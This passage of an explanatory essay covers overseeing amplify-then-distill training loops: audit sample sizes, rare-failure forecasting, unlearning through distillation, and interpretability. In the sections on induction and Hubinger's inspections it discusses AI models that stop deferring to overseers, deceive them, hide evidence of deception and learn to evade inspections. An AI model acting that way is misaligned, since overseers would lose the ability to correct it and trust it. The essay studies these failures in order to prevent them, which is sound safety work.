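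This makes it hard to say what each round is supposed to preserve. The plan works like a proof by induction, in which the first model is aligned, and if one model is aligned, the next is too. The second step fails if "aligned" only means that a model behaves well at its current level of ability. Christiano therefore uses a stronger definition, in which an aligned model takes no unaligned actions and also judges more powerful successors in a way that keeps them aligned, including in how they judge their own successors.

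The induction works with that definition, but most of the difficulty moves to the first step, where people would have to establish that a fairly weak model will make sound judgements about systems much stronger than itself. One critic expects that any definition that makes the induction work will either be too narrow to be useful or already contain a full account of what people want, in which case the induction adds nothing.

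One reply is that early models don't need a full account of human values. They could start out unsure what people want, ask for feedback and defer to the answers. This might continue for many rounds, with the models learning more about what people want as they become more capable. This seems the more promising way to defend the scheme, because deference looks easier to specify than a complete set of values. This defense still depends on each model remaining willing to defer once it no longer needs people's help.

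Smaller steps make it easier for one model to judge the next, but they require more rounds. If each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that alignment survives every round is about 90% over 100 rounds and 50% over 700. As with ordinary errors, these figures assume that no later round can repair a failure. An aligned model might repair a small lapse in its successor, but a successor that has stopped deferring to it may not allow the repair.

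No experiment has settled this question. Christiano and colleagues' tasks had right and wrong answers, and the distilled model, X, could misbehave only by answering wrongly. Their results bear on how errors in answers spread, but not on whether a system keeps its aims as it becomes more powerful.

### Starting again from clean weights

One way to limit accumulation is to restart from the original model every round, as STaR and ReST-EM do, so that only the training data passes from one round to the next. This removes any change in an earlier model that doesn't affect what it writes. But the teacher and student then share a base model, the condition under which subliminal learning is most reliable. Restarting also doesn't remove anything that was already in the original model.

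Starting the student from random weights has a stronger effect. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text. They also pretrained an "oracle" of the same design on the English half alone, so it never learned Korean. They then distilled the oracle into two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the oracle's outputs almost perfectly on both English and Korean text.

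The three models' outputs were nearly identical. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on Korean for 500 steps. The student that began as the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, while the student that began from random weights learned it at about the oracle's speed. The Korean had stayed in the first student's weights even though training had removed it from the student's outputs. The researchers found the same result in models trained on arithmetic, where the ability to remove was multiplication and division.

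This is the clearest evidence against relying on matched behaviour alone. Two students can match an approved teacher on every tested input and still behave differently after a little further training. Most loops for language models produce students like the first one, because they adjust a pretrained network. A network trained from random weights, like the Hex player, has no hidden behaviour left over from pretraining.

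Because an oracle is rarely available, Lee and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary "unlearning" methods, which suppress an ability in an existing model but leave it easy to restore. Distilling the suppressed model into a randomly initialized network made the ability much harder to restore, in some cases almost as hard as if the model had never learned it. The student learned the teacher's behavior without picking up most of its suppressed ability.

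The obvious drawback is cost, because a fresh network has to learn everything again. The researchers therefore tried damaging the suppressed model instead of replacing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α runs from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which replaces them completely with noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. At its strongest setting, this method produced a model as resistant to relearning as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much computation.

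Training a fresh student removes only what doesn't show in the teacher's outputs. After one unlearning method, the arithmetic teacher still had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% after another, and its student was less resistant to relearning. The developer also has to know which ability to suppress, because an unwanted habit that nobody has identified will still show in the teacher's outputs, and the student will learn it. The student would at least not share its teacher's starting weights, which should make subliminal transfer less likely, although *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that such transfer can happen without shared starting weights.

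## How can an overseer check the distilled model itself?

The simplest check is to rerun the slow process on some of the student's fast answers and count the disagreements. Suppose the overseer draws *n* answers at random and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement were ε, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) turns this into a rule for planning audits. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the rate is at most ε, the overseer needs a clean sample of

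n ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − ε))

If about 3,000 fast answers all match the slow ones, the overseer can be 95% confident that no more than one fast answer in 1,000 differs from the slow one. That would still allow up to 1,000 disagreements in a million answers. Lowering the bound to one in a million, at the same confidence, would take about 3 million checks with no disagreements.

The audit takes a modest amount of compute when the student answers many questions. For example, Yu, Xu and colleagues' distilled judge uses 4 tokens per decision, while the slow procedure uses about 2,100. A million fast decisions take 4 million tokens, and rerunning 3,000 of them with the slow procedure takes 6.3 million. Together that is about 0.5% of what the slow procedure would need for all million. The sample size depends on the bound and not on the number of answers, so the audit uses fewer tokens per answer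 as the student answers more questions.

The bound applies only to the mix of questions in the sample. If an overseer wants a bound of 0.1% for each of ten types of question, with 95% confidence that all ten hold, the formula requires 5,296 clean checks per type, or about 53,000 in total. The checks give no information about a type that never appears in the sample. For example, a random audit of KataGo's ordinary games would almost certainly have missed its weakness against rings.

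An audit measures agreement with the slow process, not correctness. If the slow process gets its subanswers from the student, the two can easily share a mistake, so it helps to have a different model or a person check part of the sample. Some disagreements are harmless noise, because a slow process that samples its reasoning can give different answers to the same question. The overseer can run it twice on some questions to see how much disagreement to expect.

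The overseer should choose the reruns for the bound at random, because the formula assumes random draws. Extra reruns can target answers the student seems unsure of, but they should be left out of the bound, and the student's confidence may be a poor guide to its errors. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a widely used language model that runs on people's own devices, and found that its confidence was stuck near one end of the scale and did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

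### Failures too rare to sample

When a model is heavily used, even very rare failures matter. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling is impractical. At one in a billion, the formula above gives 3 billion clean checks.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to extrapolate from small tests. Even when a model responds safely to a question, there is some probability *p* that it would have given the harmful output. For a specific output, one forward pass is enough to calculate *p*, so nobody has to wait for the failure to happen. The method takes the ten riskiest questions in a test and fits a straight line between the logarithm of a question's rarity and the score

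ψ = −log(−log p)

This means the exponent of the largest *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has *p* = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has *p* = 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a *p* of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

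Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful as a warning but too rough to be a guarantee. The method also depends on the test questions resembling those in later use, so it offers little protection against someone who searches for a weakness.

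Other methods steer the sampling towards a chosen failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal values to judge which half-written outputs look more likely to end in that failure, and periodically shifts more of the sampling to them. This estimated rare failures more efficiently and reliably than direct sampling, but the overseer still has to know which failure to look for.

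### Looking inside the student during training

Christiano has proposed letting the overseer see the student's internal state while judging its answers. Otherwise, the student may have relevant information that the overseer lacks. In the transit example, a student might recommend one design because of a crude rule about long tunnels. The recommendation alone would not reveal the rule, but the student's internal state might. An amplified overseer could divide the inspection among many copies of a model, as it divides any other question.

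Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a version of this called imitative amplification with intermittent oversight. As in iterated amplification, a model M learns to imitate Amp(M), the team of a person and M. Each time the target of imitation changes, Amp(M) also inspects M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. It can use tools that interpret the network's internal values, and it can search for inputs that make M misbehave.

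A model that has begun to deceive its overseer may also try to hide the evidence, so Hubinger wants inspections frequent enough to catch deception as it starts. The schedule ensures that the overseer is at least as strong as any system the student has learned to imitate. But hiding a problem may be easier than finding one, and the student could still become stronger than the overseer by finding a more compact way to do what the system it imitates does.

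Hubinger suggests that a simpler property that rules out deception may be easier to verify. One candidate is myopia. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches the answer it should imitate, rather than by the output's consequences. Nobody yet has a reliable test for myopia in a large network. If training tends to produce networks too opaque to pass the inspection, the loop stops, and developers who skip the inspection advance faster than those who don't.

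One variant trains the student directly to lower Amp(M)'s estimate of the probability of catastrophe. This uses the inspection in every update but carries the same risk as training against a step grader. The student may learn to avoid whatever the inspection detects, which would leave the overseer without an independent test.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, wants to use a network's weights, rather than samples of its behaviour, to calculate how often it will fail. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains the guiding rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. It also warns against inspecting a network one neuron at a time, because deception would lie in how the parts interact. This is a problem for any overseer that splits the inspection into small pieces.

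ARC, like Hubinger, wants to watch training as it happens, but for a different reason. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless, but someone who had followed the training could have recorded each structure as it formed.

ARC's best result so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network on random inputs. It is more efficient than sampling when averaged over networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because their weights are far from random. ARC has not yet fully solved any non-trivial case of using this non-random structure to improve estimates, so the approach is a long way from checking a distilled language model.

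### What people have learned from AlphaZero's network

Interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, has made more progress in chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it never saw a human game. An overseer can therefore describe the network partly in familiar terms, but finding a concept with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it to choose moves.

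Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't already have. They represent a concept as a direction **v** in the network's internal values **z**. For a given position, they take the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred (marked +) and a worse line (marked −), and find the **v** with the smallest total size, ‖**v**‖₁, for which

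**v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

This can also yield directions that mean nothing or that describe familiar ideas, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had agreed with the final network on fewer than 20% of the positions, on positions that illustrate the concept, then measured whether it chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that internal values from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than those from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

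Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose a natural developing move, while AlphaZero first provoked a small pawn advance that made a later queen sacrifice work.

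Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The sample was tiny, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the players may just have become more willing to look for strange moves. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the scores show that the players learned to agree with AlphaZero.

This is still encouraging for an overseer, because it suggests that people can learn some of what a loop has put into a network and then judge it. But the method gives no written description of a concept. The grandmasters learned from examples, so they gained better intuition rather than a rule they could check. The filters also select for concepts that are easy to teach, while an overseer most needs to find harmful concepts, including those that are hard to teach.

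### Letting the fast model only propose

Inspecting the model matters much less if something else tests each answer before anyone relies on it. Lean does this for proofs, and a game program does a weaker version when it searches before playing the network's top-rated move. For multiplication, casting out nines catches many mistakes. This method adds up the digits of each number until one digit remains. To check 12 × 34 = 408, 12 becomes 3 and 34 becomes 7. Their product, 21, becomes 3, and so does 408, so the answer passes. The wrong answer 418 becomes 4 and fails. But a simple check can miss some errors. The wrong answer 480 also becomes 3, so casting out nines doesn't catch swapped digits.

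When an answer fails a check, the system can run the slow process instead. If a fast answer takes 1 unit of compute, the slow process takes 100, and 5% of answers fail, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units plus the compute for checking. That is still far below the 100 units needed to run the slow process every time.

In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) analyse the same arrangement in the search for new materials and other designs, where a fast model predicts the result of a costly experiment. They let predictions decide what to try next but require every conclusion to rest on real evaluations. Under this rule, the model's errors can waste experiments but can't make a false conclusion more likely. If predictions count as measurements, this protection disappears. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a search always certifies the wrong candidate without running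 any experiment, because the model's predictions keep agreeing with each other. An overseer who audits a student with a slow process built from that student should worry about the same failure.

Random audits can badly understate errors when a system picks the highest-rated of many candidates. Suppose the fast model greatly overrates one candidate in 1,000. If the system always picks the highest-rated of 100 candidates, the chance that it picks an overrated one can be almost 10%. With 1,000 candidates, it can reach 63%. The same problem applies to amplification, which often chooses among many attempts.

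The remedy is to audit the choices the system actually makes. Suppose the system picks one candidate from each group of 100, and an overseer wants to show that at most 1% of its picks are bad. Checking random candidates would take about 30,000 checks with no errors found, because the error rate among candidates would have to be below 0.01%. Checking only the picks would take about 300. An audit no longer applies once the model is retrained, so an amplify-then-distill loop would need a new one every round.

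In their experiments, screening candidates with an audited model cut the number of real evaluations per certified design by a factor of 25, or 14 when they included the evaluations used for training and auditing, spread over a run of 100 designs. Screening saves evaluations when any sufficiently good design will do. Finding the best item on a fixed list of unrelated options requires real evidence about every item, so a fast model saves nothing there. Checking the fast model's proposals at the time of use also doesn't reveal good options it never proposed.

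### Distilling into rules or code

Another way to keep a student open to inspection is to make it something other than a neural network. Researchers in the 1980s built symbolic systems that compiled solved problems into rules. In explanation-based learning, a program first uses its existing knowledge to prove why a solution works. It then replaces every detail the proof doesn't depend on with a variable. From 12 × 34 = 12 × 30 + 12 × 4, such a program could derive the rule

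a × (10b + c) = 10ab + ac

The proof doesn't depend on the numbers 12, 3 and 4, so one solved example justifies the rule for all numbers. An overseer can trace the rule back to the proof, which stays on record.

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom's system Soar does something similar, called chunking. When Soar can't determine its next step, it sets up a subgoal and searches for a solution. It then traces which facts the solution depended on and stores a new rule, with those facts as the conditions and the solution as the action. The next time the conditions hold, the rule fires and Soar skips the search. Soar therefore does both amplification and distillation, and every rule it learns this way has a justification attached.

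These justifications were only as good as the record of what the solution depended on. For example, a program might plan a route over a bridge after finding no notice that the bridge is closed. If it records the facts it used but not the absence of a notice, the new rule will send later trips over the bridge even when there is a closure notice. Soar's chunks sometimes overgeneralised for reasons like this. Explanation-based learning could also go wrong if the knowledge behind the proof was false or incomplete. A system with thousands of learned rules could also spend more time matching them to the situation than it saved by not searching.

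The older systems also needed people to supply their knowledge in symbols. *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026) gets this knowledge from a language model. The model reads the rules of a control task, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, and revises a simple starting program. It runs each version, examines the results and tries again, up to 30 times in each run. A version replaces the current best only if it scores higher, and the final program is then tested under separate conditions. The language model's weights never change, and the finished program runs without it.

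The table compares the best of these programs with the strongest of the neural networks that Zheng and colleagues trained by conventional reinforcement learning. Scores are averages over 27 tasks on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Student | Score | Time to build | Time to run all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.204 | – | – |
| Neural network | 0.656 | 5.1 hours | 147 seconds |
| Distilled program | 0.728 | 23 hours | 96 seconds |

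The programs ran on an ordinary processor and the networks on a graphics card. The networks were small and had at most a million training steps per task, so the comparison doesn't show that programs beat neural networks in general. The gain in speed over the teacher is much clearer. When a language model chose every push itself, it balanced the pole perfectly but took 9.4 hours for a single run of 500 steps.

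The benchmark's rules make the code easier to inspect because a program can't load pretrained weights, import other software, or use files or the internet. But readable code can still lack a justification. Soar's rules come with a record of the steps behind them, whereas program distillation checks outcomes and keeps whatever scores best. About half of the revisions only changed numbers. A reader might see that a program pushes right when the pole leans by more than a certain angle without knowing why that angle is correct. The experiments measure how well and how quickly the programs perform, not how reliably people can find faults in them.

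Zheng and colleagues also mention VIPER, an earlier method that copies a neural policy into a decision tree. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that another program can verify. Verification can give a stronger guarantee than reading the code, but someone still has to state exactly what safe behaviour is. Both methods suit tasks that a short set of rules can describe, but nobody knows how to write a readable program that summarises novels as well as a language model does.

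### Which check suits which task?

The choice depends mainly on whether a cheap test of each answer exists, how often the task repeats and who chooses the questions:

| Task | Most suitable check | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and fully specified programs | Test every output | Some time, and correct answers that the checker can't confirm |
| Simple control tasks | Distil into readable code | Hours of building, and skills that short code can't express |
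| Many similar judgements, such as comparing replies | Rerun a random sample | Little speed, but rare errors get through |
| Rare decisions, such as choosing a transit system | Run the slow process every time | All the speed that distillation gained |

A general-purpose assistant fits none of these well. It has to answer quickly, few of its answers are easy to test, and its users choose the questions. The overseer's best option is probably to combine random reruns on recent questions with forecasts of rare failures and inspections during training. The reruns at least reflect what users ask, as long as the overseer keeps drawing new samples.

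The transit decision is easier in one respect because a fast answer has little value when a city decides once and lives with the result for decades. The overseer can keep the slow process, read each subquestion and answer, and use the distilled model only to suggest questions nobody had thought to ask.
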